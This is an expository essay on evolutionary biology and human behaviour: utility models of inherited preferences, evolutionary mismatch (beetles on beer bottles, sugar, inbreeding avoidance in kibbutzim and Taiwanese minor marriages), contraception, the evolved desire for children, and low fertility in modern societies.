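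The model can also explain why people find cashews harder to resist on the table than in the pantry. A forager who thinks a hunt is too dangerous may well be right, because she can observe the conditions. She is more likely to be wrong if she thinks food is plentiful enough to pass up the meat in front of her, because famine can follow many good years. A stronger liking for meat would make her eat it, but also send her on dangerous hunts. If instead the sight of uneaten meat makes her uncomfortable, she will eat what is there and still use her judgement about hunting. Selection can therefore favour desires that depend on sights and smells.

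### Inherited information and local information

Robson and Luis Rayo reach a similar conclusion without assuming that people reason badly. In the model in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012), the individual just lacks some of the relevant information. The evolutionary past contains evidence, *s*, about things that stay the same, such as the energy in fatty food. Only the individual has the local evidence, *t*, about things like where the food is today. As a metaphor for natural selection, the paper describes "Nature" as an employer and the individual as its employee. Nature knows *s* and can choose what the employee wants, but can't tell the employee anything.

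Rayo and Robson prove that, under certain assumptions, the individual will make the best choice possible in the light of both kinds of evidence if her utility is

U = y + α(x, s)

In this model, *y* stands for her offspring, adjusted for quality, *x* is what she does, and α is an additional liking or dislike for doing it. Their main assumptions are that each action has diminishing returns, that doing more of one action doesn't make another less worthwhile, and that higher values of *s* and *t* are both signs that she should do more of every action. They also show that a desire for offspring alone would lead to worse choices except in special cases.

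Suppose that the evidence from the evolutionary past suggests eating 10 units of fat, with an error variance of 1, and the local evidence suggests 4, with an error variance of 3. The inherited evidence is three times as precise, so the best choice is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 4 = 8.5 units. A woman who wanted only offspring, and had only the local evidence, would eat 4. If fitness falls with the square of the distance from the ideal amount, Rayo and Robson's formula for her utility is

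U = y − [λ/(1 − λ)](x − s)²

where λ is the inherited evidence's share of the total precision, here 0.75. The second term is a liking for amounts near 10, with a weight of 3. It leads her to eat 8.5 units, though she never learns why 10 would be a sensible amount.

This liking should weaken as the local evidence improves relative to the inherited evidence, and disappear if the local evidence is perfect or the inherited evidence is worthless. It would also be unnecessary if people were born knowing what could be learned from the evolutionary past. In any of these cases, a pure desire for offspring would do as well as anything else. In a later version of the paper, Rayo and Robson criticize the common view that the strength of a preference is proportional to what its object contributes to fitness. They observe that hikers on Baffin Island, in the Canadian Arctic, worry more about polar bears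 than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers seldom have a good reason to approach a bear but have many good reasons to cross a river, so selection has left decisions about rivers largely to their own judgement.

Both models are theoretical, and in both, people still want reproductive success. The models explain why people would want food as well as offspring, but not why people would lack a desire for offspring. Tooby and Cosmides's view that no human mechanism has fitness as its goal therefore needs other support. As Rayo and Robson point out, other utility functions would produce the same choices as their formula, so accurate predictions from it would not show that people have a desire for offspring.

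### Whether understanding reproduction creates the motive

People now know how conception works and what genes are, and statisticians can combine the records of more than a million lives. If people have many limited motives because of ignorance, perhaps this knowledge should replace those motives with a desire for fitness. Paul Turke suggested that consciousness evolved to cope with new social conditions by combining information from more specific mechanisms and imagining what might happen. Symons thought it odd to look for a general fitness-maximizer in consciousness, because researchers who shared Turke's approach had insisted that people don't consciously try to maximize their fitness, and had even argued that people maximize it better when they are unaware of doing so.

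The economists' models suggest why knowledge wouldn't be enough. In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, new information changes the forager's estimates of *p* and *q*, but not how much she values eating or surviving to reproduce. Similarly, a woman who learns that a clinic could help her have ten children will go there only if she wants them, or wants something they would bring her.

New knowledge could make an inherited desire less useful. Suppose the woman in the fat example reads a book on nutrition and learns everything about fat that could be learned from the evolutionary past. She now correctly believes that 8.5 units would be best for her fitness, but she still has her old liking for amounts near 10. The same evidence therefore counts twice, once through her belief and once through her liking, and by Rayo and Robson's formula she will eat about 9.6 units. She would do better without the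 liking, but reading the book doesn't remove it.

Someone who understands evolution can still decide to leave as many descendants as possible, but that decision needs a motive, perhaps pride, religious duty or a love of children. If some people had a heritable tendency to want descendants once they understood evolution, and left more of them as a result, the tendency could spread. But biologists have known about genes for only about five generations, far fewer than the 1,800 it took for the liking for the root to spread.

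## Evolutionary mismatch

Technology changes faster than genes do, so an inherited liking can outlast the conditions that made it useful. People may enjoy sweet food because this taste helped their ancestors find ripe fruit, even if most of the sweet things they now consume are soft drinks. Biologists use the term "evolutionary mismatch" for cases like this, in which an adaptation fails to promote fitness because present conditions differ from the ancestral environment.

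Lloyd, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Mismatch and How To Evaluate It*, define mismatch more broadly. They include traits that were already useless or harmful, provided that the traits do new harm in a new environment. Birds on remote islands, for example, often lose their fear of predatory mammals. Fearless birds may have had more time to feed, or mutations may have destroyed a fear that no longer mattered, but either way the loss harms the birds when predators arrive. Lloyd and colleagues count harm to well-being as well as harm to fitness, so a disease that begins at seventy may be a mismatch even if it has almost no effect on how many descendants people leave.

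### The ancestral environment of an adaptation

Tooby and Cosmides define the environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA) as a statistical composite of the ancestral conditions that affected a particular adaptation, with each condition weighted by how often ancestors met it and how much it affected fitness. They reject the picture of the ancestral environment as the African savanna or the Stone Age.

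Suppose a sweet taste meant useful food 95% of the time in the wet season and 70% in the dry season, and people came across four-fifths of their sweet food in the wet season. The reliability of sweetness in the composite is then 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, though sweetness was not 90% reliable in either season. If mistakes were more dangerous in the dry season, that season would get more than one-fifth of the weight.

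Each adaptation has its own environment of evolutionary adaptedness (EEA). The EEA for language begins with the first traces of language, long after eyes evolved. Tooby and Cosmides use "Pleistocene" as shorthand for the human EEA because they think nearly all human adaptations took their modern form by the end of that period. They make a few exceptions, such as the ability of adults in herding peoples to digest milk.

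According to Symons, an environment is novel if at least one feature to which the species is adapted now lies outside its historical range. Its other features may be unchanged. Gravity and conditions in the womb are probably much as they always were, even for people whose food and neighbours are very different from those of their ancestors.

### How a useful rule becomes harmful

Consider the rule "eat what is sweet". Let it add 2 units of fitness when sweetness signals useful food and subtract 1 when it does not. If sweetness is reliable with probability *p*, the average result is

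2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Suppose that eating sweet food adds 2 units of fitness when the food is beneficial and subtracts 1 when it is not. If sweet food is beneficial 90% of the time, a rule of eating it yields 1.7 units on average, so selection favours the rule over ignoring sweetness, which yields nothing. At 30%, the rule yields −0.1. The break-even point is one-third. Someone who follows the rule below that point may enjoy sweet food as much as her ancestors did, even though eating it lowers her fitness on average.

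A rule can also fail while its cue remains reliable. Sugary drinks contain energy, but people who already eat enough gain nothing from more of it. If energy now has a value of −0.5 instead of 2, the rule yields 0.9 × (−0.5) + 0.1 × (−1) = −0.55. Diet drinks, by contrast, make sweetness a less reliable sign of energy.

Selection can disfavor the rule even when its average yield is above zero. At 50% reliability the rule still yields 0.5, but a more selective rule that yielded 0.8 would replace it.

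### Harm that is not mismatch

Traits can be harmful even in the conditions in which they evolved. Some harmful traits are by-products of traits that increase fitness. For example, blood is red because haemoglobin, which carries oxygen, is red. If the colour helped predators follow wounded animals, it would have been a disadvantage from the start.

Other harms come from trade-offs, where the same gene also brings a benefit. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a serious blood disease. Where malaria is common, selection keeps the gene even though some children inherit two copies. In a country without malaria, the gene still causes the disease but its protection is useless, so it is mismatched to that environment.

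An organism may also lose fitness because another organism exploits it. A reed warbler that feeds a cuckoo chick is following a rule that normally keeps its own young alive. Cuckoos may have exploited warblers for thousands of generations, in which case the warbler's environment is not new. Manipulation and mismatch can occur together, as when a company makes a snack that is hard to stop eating from ingredients that people's ancestors never tasted.

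### Beetles and beer bottles

Gwynne and Rentz (1983), in *Beetles on the Bottle*, reported that males of an Australian jewel beetle, *Julodimorpha bakewelli*, tried to copulate with beer bottles. They suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflected from small bumps on it. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that the two biologists then laid four bottles on open ground. Within half an hour, two of the bottles had attracted beetles. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and none left until the researchers removed it. One male held on while ants bit his genitals. The bottles had been dry for a long time, so beer was not the attraction.

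Before people threw bottles by the roadside, a male that approached anything with the right colour and shine would presumably have found a female. The bottles create an evolutionary trap, in which a cue that used to guide animals to a good choice guides them to a bad one.

Van Den Berg (2021), in *This beetle's misplaced affection has deadly consequences*, describes male beetles' drive to mate with bottles as "supernormal". A supernormal stimulus provokes a stronger response than the natural object does. The test with four bottles doesn't establish that the bottles had this effect, because it didn't offer the males a choice between a bottle and a female.

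### Sugar, salt and fat

Symons regards new environments as natural experiments, and suggests that researchers may learn more about evolved appetites from fast food than from hunter-gatherer diets. Restaurants that compete for customers have a strong incentive to find out which foods people find hard to resist.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* calls ice cream a "superstimulus" with more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. This is wrong for individual ingredients, since honey contains far more sugar than ice cream and many nuts contain more fat. The combination is new, and so is the ability to eat it every day with little effort. Yudkowsky also overstates his case when he writes that nobody who was deliberately maximizing inclusive fitness would eat a cookie unless they were starving, because one cookie has no noticeable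 effect on anybody's number of descendants.

There is better evidence that these tastes damage health than that they reduce fitness. *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses* discusses an older proposal that genes favoured in past environments cause type 2 diabetes when people live on industrial diets. It accepts some criticisms of the proposal but finds the central idea compelling. However, much of the resulting illness comes after people have had their children. Obesity can make it harder to conceive, but to establish a mismatch in the narrow sense, researchers would have to show that people with a weaker taste for such foods would now have greater fitness.

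### Smoking among the Efe

Smoking among the Efe is a more likely case of reduced fitness, because it harmed young adults' health and used up their time and goods. A plausible explanation is that tobacco and cannabis act directly on brain mechanisms that used to respond to food or other useful things, so people feel rewarded without obtaining anything useful.

Even so, the case is incomplete. Bailey found that smoking correlated with poverty, and poverty with having fewer wives, but this doesn't imply that smokers had fewer wives. Poverty may also have made smoking more attractive, although heavy smokers passed up opportunities, which suggests that smoking contributed to their poverty. And until someone identifies the mechanisms the drugs act on, the claim of mismatch lacks an account of what those mechanisms evolved to do.

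### Children reared together

Tooby and Cosmides explain sexual avoidance on the kibbutzim with a mechanism that goes back to the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck, who proposed in 1891 that people who live closely together from early childhood develop an innate aversion to sex with each other. They call the communal nurseries an "environmental mutation", meaning a change in a condition that the mechanism needed to stay constant.

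The usual evidence comes from the anthropologist Joseph Shepher, who examined the marriages of people raised on 211 kibbutzim. *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion* (Shor and Simchai, 2009) reports that only 14 of his 2,769 couples came from the same peer group, and none of those 14 had been together throughout their first six years. Shepher had calculated that about 4% of the marriages, or about 110, should be within the group.

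Shor and Simchai argue that marriages are a poor measure of attraction. Almost all the young people went into the army, where they met other possible partners, and several earlier studies had found that kibbutz society disapproved of sex between peers. Shor and Simchai therefore interviewed 60 people who had lived with their peers from birth to at least age six. Of these, 32 had been attracted to at least one peer, 26 described themselves as indifferent, and two reported aversion. Three had had consensual intercourse with a peer. Half of those interviewed mentioned not wanting to harm the group as a reason they weren't attracted to peers or didn't act on an attraction.

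These interviews are good evidence against a general aversion, but not against a weakening of attraction. Interviewees had about six peers of the opposite sex on average, and being attracted to any one of them counted as attraction to peers. Some interviewees said they had been attracted to their peers, but less than to other people. Later research also found that kibbutz peers who had lived together longer felt more aversion to sex with each other.

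Taiwan provides a better test because couples there did marry. Until the middle of the twentieth century, a family could adopt a girl, often as an infant, and raise her to marry their son. *Reformulating (Yet Again) the Incest Avoidance Problem*, by the anthropologist Arthur Wolf, compares these "minor marriages" with "major marriages", in which the bride and groom usually met on their wedding day. Wolf used household registers to reconstruct more than 20,000 marriages. When the wife had joined the family at an early age, fertility was 40% lower than in major marriages and divorce was three times as likely. Fertility also rose with the wife's age when she first met her future husband, from 185 births per thousand years of marriage for those under one year old to 229 for three-year-olds and 265 for ten-year-olds.

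Critics have suggested that adoption itself was traumatic, that families treated adopted girls badly, or that minor marriages were less prestigious. Adoption and low prestige can't easily explain the trend, because girls who arrived at ten were also adopted and also made minor marriages. Wolf also looked at families that adopted a girl before their son was born, so that the husband was the infant when the couple met. The birth rate in these marriages was 193, not much higher than the 180 in comparable marriages where the wife was the infant. The birth rate seems to depend on the younger partner's age when the couple met, whether that partner is the husband or the wife, and the girl's unhappiness at leaving her parents wouldn't explain that.

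Shor and Simchai point out that minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so the effect was far from total. But because these couples were unrelated, a mechanism that had protected their ancestors from inbreeding reduced the number of children they had, with no benefit. This makes minor marriage a more convincing example of mismatch than the kibbutz, where young people could easily marry someone else.

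### What would show that a trait is mismatched

A claim of mismatch compares how a trait affects fitness in an old environment and a new one. Lloyd and colleagues say that researchers should identify the population, the trait and how it is inherited, and then establish how the trait affects fitness in each environment and by what mechanism.

In a model case of evolutionary mismatch, aquatic insects lay their eggs on solar panels, where the eggs die. Gábor Horváth and his colleagues suspected that the insects find water by the polarized light it reflects. They measured the light from the panels and found that it was a stronger cue than the light from water. Given a choice, the insects preferred the panels, which makes the panels a supernormal stimulus. When the researchers changed the cue by adding white borders to the panels, the panels became between 10 and 26 times less attractive to the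 insects, as the hypothesis predicted.

Evidence of harm does not by itself establish a mismatch. Atherosclerosis (hardening of the arteries) could be due to an infection, a side effect of something useful, old age in people who would once have died younger, or a diet to which human bodies are not adapted. Elderly hunter-gatherers today should also have it if old age is the whole explanation, but should largely escape it if diet is the cause. Questionnaires such as the one in *Mind the gap*, which measures how mismatched a person's way of life is, can help to show that certain habits are associated with poor health, but they provide no evidence about the past.

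Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, note that few high-quality, reproducible studies examine how industrialization affects human fitness. They recommend exposing people to natural and industrial surroundings for days instead of minutes, measuring bodily functions that matter to survival and reproduction, and identifying which features of the surroundings cause any differences. Such studies would be an improvement, though a modern forest only approximates the conditions in which any particular human adaptation evolved.

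Researchers also need to specify what kind of mismatch they mean. Griffiths and Bourrat (2023) distinguish three kinds in *Integrating evolutionary, developmental and physiological mismatch*. Lloyd and colleagues describe a developmental case from the Netherlands, where a famine lasted seven months during the Second World War. Children in the womb at the time developed a metabolism suited to scarcity, and many had metabolic disorders when food became plentiful. This mismatch arose within a single lifetime. Some philosophers think the various uses of "mismatch" make the concept vague. Bourrat and Griffiths, in *The Idea of Mismatch in Evolutionary Medicine*, reply that the theory is rigorous and that the uses vary because it distinguishes several forms of mismatch.

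### How much anyone knows about the past

Turke, like Hughes, distrusted explanations that rely on the distant past. He also thought that talk of the EEA treated the past as a "featureless monolith". Tooby and Cosmides answered that the EEA is a composite, which can include any amount of variation, and that the difficulty of studying ancestral conditions does not justify substituting present ones. They added that some ancestral conditions are much easier to establish than others.

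This reply is fair for some of the cases above. Explaining minor marriages requires knowing only that siblings usually grew up together and that inbreeding was harmful. A claim that depended on the size of ancestral groups or their marriage customs would be much less certain.

### Recent genetic change

Turke also asked why the last 500 generations, roughly the time since farming began, should matter less than the 500 before them. Tooby and Cosmides replied that they don't, but that the proper comparison is between the last 500 and the last 50,000, which are "100 times more important". That figure gives every generation equal weight. But strong selection over a few hundred generations can alter what weak selection built up over thousands, so a period's importance doesn't depend only on its number of generations. Tooby and Cosmides also say that the relevant length of time depends on the adaptation.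 One that requires a single gene can evolve as fast as the gene can spread, whereas a complex one requires changes in many genes.

In *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, Laland and Brown (2006) argue that evolution is often fast. They cite a review of 63 studies of natural selection in which the median strength of selection, on a standard scale, was 0.16. At that strength, they say, a trait would shift by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years in humans. This is correct if a quarter of the variation in the trait is heritable (0.16 × 0.25 × 25 = 1) and selection pushes in the same direction throughout.

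One human example comes from yam farmers in West Africa. They cleared forest, which left more standing water for mosquitoes to breed in. Malaria increased, and the sickle-cell gene became more common. Peoples who spoke related languages but farmed differently showed no such increase.

Laland and Brown's best human examples concern digestion and disease, not motives. However, they point out that the genetic basis of nearly all the proposed psychological mechanisms is unknown, so it is premature to claim confidently that these mechanisms must change slowly. The dispute hardly matters for some mismatches, such as those involving cheap sugar and factory-made cigarettes. These products have been common for about ten generations at most, too short a time for much genetic change even at the speed Laland and Brown suggest.

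### Surroundings that people build for themselves

Laland and Brown's main objection is that people alter their surroundings to suit themselves, a process they call niche construction. People who light fires and wear clothes in a cold climate may feel much the same temperatures as their ancestors did in a warm one. When people crowded into cities, measles, smallpox and typhoid spread, but many cities eventually built sewers and purified their water. Laland and Brown accept that the taste for salt, fat and sugar is mismatched, but regard it as an exception. They suspect that humans are better matched to their surroundings than other primates are.

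Their chief evidence, which Tooby had also noted, is the growth of the human population since people took up farming. This growth shows that modern conditions as a whole have allowed more people to survive and reproduce, but not that every adaptation still works. Farming and medicine can increase a population while a strong taste for sugar lowers the fitness of the people who have it. Laland and Brown reply that researchers can also use growth rates to estimate relative fitness, and that modern practices must compare well with those of the Pleistocene. But that compares two ways of life, while a claim of mismatch is about how well a particular inherited trait works under one of them.

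Yong and Kanazawa (2025), in *Why evolutionary mismatches are ubiquitous while evolutionary matches are rare*, take nearly the opposite view of technology. They observe that researchers often discuss mismatches but seldom mention matches. By itself, that is weak evidence that matches are rare, because successes attract less attention than failures. For example, a drinking cup fits the human hand and mouth very well, as Laland and Brown remark, but few people would write a paper about it.

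Niche construction cannot be relied on to prevent mismatch, because people change their environment to get what they like, for example by sweetening food and heating houses, rather than to increase their fitness. Heating a house in winter still helps people survive. But when satisfying a liking no longer brings its old benefit, getting better at satisfying it can make the mismatch worse. Contraception, which allows people to have sex without having children, may be the most important example, and low fertility may be partly a mismatch of the same kind.

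## Contraception and the wish for children

A wish for descendants did not have to evolve, because people who wanted sex and looked after the resulting babies would pass on their genes anyway. A couple using contraception can enjoy sex as much as their ancestors did without having a baby, so they satisfy the desire without serving its function, which is reproduction. This is the most common example of human goals diverging from genetic fitness.

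The contraception example depends on whether people want children as well as sex. In *Reflections on Demographic, Evolutionary, and Genetic Approaches to the Study of Human Reproductive Behavior* (2003), the demographer John Hobcraft asks whether evolution predisposed people to have sex or to reproduce. Either predisposition would have ensured regular conception in a traditional society, but the implications differ once people can separate sex from reproduction. Good contraception might be enough to make births rare if people want only sex, but if they also have an innate wish to reproduce, very low fertility requires other desires strong enough to outweigh it.

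### Contraceptive use

In 2024, 871 million women used modern contraceptive methods such as the pill, implants and sterilization, up from 552 million in 1994, according to the United Nations' Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025). Nearly 78% of women who wanted to avoid pregnancy used a modern method, but more than 250 million did not. WHO's *Family planning/contraception methods* (2025) gives a similar number of users for 2021, about 46% of the 1.9 billion women aged 15 to 49.

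People can have small families without modern contraception. French couples began to limit their families in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before most other Europeans, mainly through withdrawal and abstinence. *A global perspective on contemporary trends in the use of withdrawal* (Kantorová et al., 2026) reports that the number of people using these two methods is growing, and that some countries have reached low fertility since 1970 while relying on them heavily.

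People also limited births by marrying late. Lant Pritchett (1994), in *Desired Fertility and the Impact of Population Policies*, notes that European countries had about 31 births a year per 1,000 people around 1800, compared with 38 in low-income countries other than China and India in 1990. The comparison is rough because these rates depend partly on how many people are of childbearing age. Norway's rate in 1800 was lower than France's, which suggests that birth control within marriage was not the only cause of low birth rates.

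Older methods of contraception, such as withdrawal and abstinence, complicate the argument that people simply pursue sex and neglect reproduction. Couples who use these methods give up some sexual pleasure because they want to avoid having another child.

### Pritchett's case that desires matter more than access

Pritchett argued that fertility differs between countries mainly because people want different numbers of children, not because some lack contraceptives. Using household surveys from dozens of developing countries, he compared each country's total fertility rate with three measures of what women wanted. The simplest was the average number of children women considered ideal. The second, the desired fertility rate, excluded births beyond the number a woman said she wanted. The third, the wanted fertility rate, relied on whether women wanted another child.

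The ideal number of children accounted for 65% of the variation in fertility between countries, the wanted fertility rate for 89% and the desired fertility rate for 92%. A country where women desired one more child had, on average, 0.93 more births per woman. Women had more children than they desired in most countries, but this excess was no larger in countries with high fertility.

Mothers may be reluctant to describe a child they already have as unwanted. Pritchett's third measure avoids this problem because a woman can say she wants no more children without calling any of her existing children unwanted. He also made a statistical correction, using the proportion of women with two, four or six children who wanted no more, and the results hardly changed.

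Contraceptive use was higher where fertility was lower, but Pritchett thought this was mainly because women who want fewer children use more contraception. Among countries with the same desired fertility, an increase of ten percentage points in modern contraceptive use was associated with only 0.17 fewer births per woman. He also estimated that avoiding a birth cost at most about $50, while raising a child cost more than $5,000 even in a household with an income of $1,500 a year.

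Knowles, Akin and Guilkey (1994), in *The Impact of Population Policies*, accepted that social and economic conditions matter a great deal, but disputed the claim that family planning programmes have little effect. They also showed that the desired fertility rate is correlated with actual fertility by construction, because researchers calculate it by subtracting unwanted births from the actual total. If no woman admitted to an unwanted birth, the two rates would be equal, whatever women had wanted.

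Another problem is that Pritchett inferred change over time from differences between countries at roughly one time. Casterline (2009), in *Demographic Transition and Unwanted Fertility*, repeated Pritchett's analysis with 238 surveys and got almost the same result. He then used a different measure of wanted births to examine how fertility had fallen in 44 countries. In the median country, 74% of the fall came from wanted births and 26% from unwanted ones. When he calculated unwanted births only among women who wanted no more children, declines in unwanted fertility were at least as important as declines in wanted fertility.

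Bongaarts (2021), in *The Effects of Family Planning Programs on Wanted and Unwanted Fertility*, found that a fall in unwanted births accounted for 40% of the decline in fertility across 54 countries, but only 14% in sub-Saharan Africa. He explains why Pritchett could have missed the importance of unwanted births. A woman who wants eight children may need all her fertile years to have them, while a woman who wants two may have twenty years left in which any pregnancy would be unwanted. So if unwanted births stay constant as women want fewer children, contraception or abortion must be preventing more of them.

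A large experiment supports Pritchett on the narrower question of whether access to contraception reduces births. Dupas, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025), in *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility*, studied 14,545 households in rural Burkina Faso. Some women received vouchers for free contraception for three years, while others received a 10% discount. The free vouchers did not reduce births, even among women who had said they couldn't afford contraception. But according to J-PAL's *The Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility in Burkina Faso*, about 92% of participants wanted more children, and many wanted six. Free contraception might have more effect in places where people want only two children.

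Bongaarts accepts that preferences are a key driver of fertility decline, so the remaining dispute is about how much contraception adds to the decline. Either way, people who can control their fertility usually still want children, though often fewer than they could raise, so the argument that people want sex and merely put up with its consequences is too simple.

### How contraception can increase fitness

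Contraception does not always reduce fitness. Suppose a woman has 24 fertile years and lives where food is scarce and children born close together often die. If she gives birth every two years, she has 12 children, of whom 45% survive, so an average of 5.4 grow up. If she gives birth every three years, she has eight, of whom 75% survive, so six grow up. If she gives birth every four years, she has six, of whom 85% survive, so 5.1 grow up. A fitness-maximizer in her position would use contraception to space her births three years apart.

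If 99% of children survived whatever the spacing, two-year intervals would be best, with nearly 12 surviving children. Even then, contraception could increase a woman's fitness by helping her avoid a pregnancy that might kill her. This does not explain why healthy couples stop at one or two children when they could raise five. Small families might conceivably produce more descendants in later generations, but in *Evolutionary Biology and Rational Choice in Models of Fertility* (2003), the economist David Lam thinks this unlikely in modern conditions.

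### Whether people have an evolved desire for children

People may have evolved a desire to nurture, which those who understand reproduction can turn into a plan to have a child. Such a desire would lead most people to want a child but not necessarily a large family, since even one child needs a lot of care. People might also satisfy it by caring for pupils, nephews or pets.

Some people describe a specific longing for a baby. One woman interviewed by the Finnish researcher Anna Rotkirch spoke of "a painful longing in my whole being" (Salon, 2012). Rotkirch told Salon that the urge seems to be strongest in the late twenties, though some women have felt it since their early teens. Men feel it too. In *Baby longing and men's reproductive motivation* (2011), Rotkirch, Väisänen and colleagues report that the longing is unrelated to men's education or economic status, and that about one man in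 three first felt it only when trying to have a child. Men were less likely than women to report that the longing had led to a birth.

*Emotional Regulation of Fertility Decision Making* (Brase and Brase, 2012) compares three explanations of "baby fever": that it is nothing more than the sex drive and maternal instincts, that it comes from culture, and that it is an adaptation that regulates the timing of births. GoodTherapy's *What Causes 'Baby Fever' in Adults?* reports their finding that the desire for a baby was quite distinct from the desire for sex in both men and women. This counts against baby fever being just the sex drive in another form. It doesn't establish that baby fever is an adaptation, because a desire that isn't an adaptation, such as the wish to own a house, can also be distinct from the sex drive.

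In a more recent essay, Rotkirch argues that young women's minds and bodies have probably evolved to be very sensitive to the timing of childbearing, because reproduction is so demanding for human mothers. A longing for a baby that comes and goes with a person's circumstances would fit the thesis that people execute adaptations. It would be a proximate goal, directed at having a baby rather than maximizing descendants, so someone who felt it could be fully satisfied after one or two births.

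Sex can lead to babies without any longing for them, but such a longing would have been useful to ancestral women if they could avoid pregnancy. *The Evolution of Concealed Ovulation* (1979), by the biologist Nancy Burley, suggests that they once could. Women today usually can't tell when they are ovulating. Burley argued that once people understood how conception happens, women who could tell would have avoided sex on those days to escape the pain and danger of childbirth. They would have left fewer descendants than women who couldn't tell, so selection would have favoured concealed ovulation.

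If Burley is right, the desire for children was too weak to overcome women's fear of childbirth, and selection removed their ability to tell when they were ovulating instead of strengthening the desire. However, nobody knows when people first understood conception, and biologists have other explanations for concealed ovulation, such as that it encourages a man to stay with his partner. Pritchett also cites research that found no systematic difference between the number of children that wives and husbands want, though Burley's argument might lead one to expect wives to want fewer.

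### What twin studies can show

If genes affect how much people want children, identical twins should be more alike in this than fraternal twins, who share only about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose the ages at which twins first try to have a child have a correlation of 0.5 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. Doubling the difference gives a heritability of 0.5, meaning that genetic differences account for half of the variation in that population. An older method compares parents with their children. The geneticist Ronald Fisher found a correlation of 0.20 between the family sizes of parents and children among about 2,000 British aristocrats, as Mills and Tropf (2015) recount in *The Biodemography of Fertility*. He doubled it to estimate that genes accounted for 40% of the variation. Mills and Tropf object that parents and children also tend to have similar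 education and wealth, which affect family size. Twin studies are meant to separate such influences from genetic ones.

Even a twin study that finds a genetic influence is weak evidence of a desire for children as such. Genes could affect when people first try to have a child, or how many they have, through schooling, health or a taste for risk. Hobcraft also points out that a study of the age at which Danish twins first tried to conceive relied on the twins' memories. In the estimates for early childbearing, shared family environment accounted for half of the variation and genes for none among Danes born between 1945 and 1952, but genes accounted for half and family environment for none among those born between 1962 and 1968. He suspects that the method can't separate the two influences reliably.

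Even a reliable heritability estimate would not show whether people have an evolved desire for children. Heritability measures how much genetic differences contribute to differences between people, so it would be zero if everyone inherited an equally strong desire for children. A high heritability would show that selection has genetic variation to act on.

### Sperm donation

A man who wanted only to maximize his fitness would be eager to donate to a sperm bank. Each child conceived from his donations would carry half his genes, just like a child he raised himself, and other people would pay for its food and schooling. He would compete for a place as a donor, offer to pay the clinic, and object to limits on how many families could use his sperm. But most men never consider donating, and many clinics have to advertise and pay for donors.

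Most men are not interested in donating sperm. Ancestral men could not have children this way, so selection never produced a desire to do it. Most men's lack of interest also suggests that when they want children, they want to know and raise them. A man who agrees to raise a child conceived with another man's sperm gets what he wants, though he passes none of his genes to the child. Some donors do want many genetic children, but this is unusual.

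### Adoption

A fitness-maximizer would be much more selective about adoption than people are. Raising an orphaned niece who would otherwise die adds half as much to a woman's inclusive fitness as having one more child of her own, so a fitness-maximizer would do it only if it lowered her expected number of children by less than 0.5. She would adopt an unrelated baby only if doing so brought some reproductive advantage, such as help with her own children.

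Infertile couples give up few births of their own by adopting, but they could instead spend the money and effort helping their relatives have more children. Many prefer to raise a stranger's baby, which makes sense if they want a child to love. But some couples go through years of painful fertility treatment before they consider adoption, so they evidently want something more specific than a child to nurture, perhaps pregnancy, a family resemblance or a child who is biologically theirs.

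### Chosen childlessness

A fitness-maximizer might have no children if this let her help her relatives enough. Under Hamilton's rule, if she gave up two children, she would have to help her brothers and sisters have more than four extra children in total. Paying for one nephew's piano lessons falls far short of this. People who choose childlessness for the sake of freedom, work or a quiet house are pursuing goals other than genetic fitness.

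People who use contraception to avoid having children may still want them. People can fast while hungry, and a person who sometimes longs for a baby may still decide that other things matter more. Others may never feel that longing. Studies of childlessness often can't distinguish between these cases, or even between people who chose not to have children and people who couldn't have any. *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, a study of Swedish twins, has this limitation, so any genetic influence it detects might act on fertility, the chances of finding a partner, or the wish for a child.

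## Whether small families leave more descendants

South Korea's total fertility rate was 0.80 in 2025, up from a low of 0.72 in 2023. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives rates of 0.63 for Seoul and 1.09 for South Jeolla, the highest of any province, so fertility is far below replacement level throughout the country. Japan's rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, the lowest on record, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Japonya'da doğurganlık oranı en düşük seviyeye geriledi*. The United Nations put the global rate at about 2.2 in 2024.

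At South Korea's 2025 fertility rate, 100 women would have 80 children, about 39 of them girls, and those girls would have about 31 children. Such low fertility proves a failure to maximize fitness only if having more children would have meant more descendants. If children from small families went on to have much bigger families than other people, having one or two children might be the best way to leave many great-grandchildren.

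### Vining's problem

Sociobiologists, who study social behaviour as a product of natural selection, assumed that people use favourable conditions to increase their genetic representation in the next generation. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Daniel Vining reviewed evidence that in modern urban societies, people with more wealth, success and measured ability had fewer children. He called this conflict the central theoretical problem of human sociobiology. He found the opposite pattern only among people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when fertility was rising, and noted that sociobiologists usually cited these people to support their assumption.

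Liu and Lummaa (2013) trace evolutionary biologists' interest in falling fertility to Vining's challenge. In the title of a 1998 review, the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder was still asking whether researchers were any closer to an evolutionary explanation of the demographic transition. This transition is the fall in death rates and then in birth rates that accompanies economic development. Parents have fewer children just when they have more resources to raise them, and rich families usually cut back earlier and further than poor ones. In England and Wales, the rich had already cut back further than the poor by the 1911 census.

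In *An Evolutionary and Ecological Analysis of Human Fertility*, Kaplan and Lancaster (2003) say that data from pre-industrial societies consistently link resources or power with more children, while studies of societies after the demographic transition find either no link or a negative one. The contrast is clearest for women's education. Among American women aged 35 to 44 in 1990, high school dropouts had 2.77 children on average, women with a high school diploma 2.22, women with a bachelor's degree 1.95 and women with a graduate degree 1.43. *Fertility Dynamics and Life History Tactics Vary by Socioeconomic Position* reports that women of higher social position in Chile also had fewer children.

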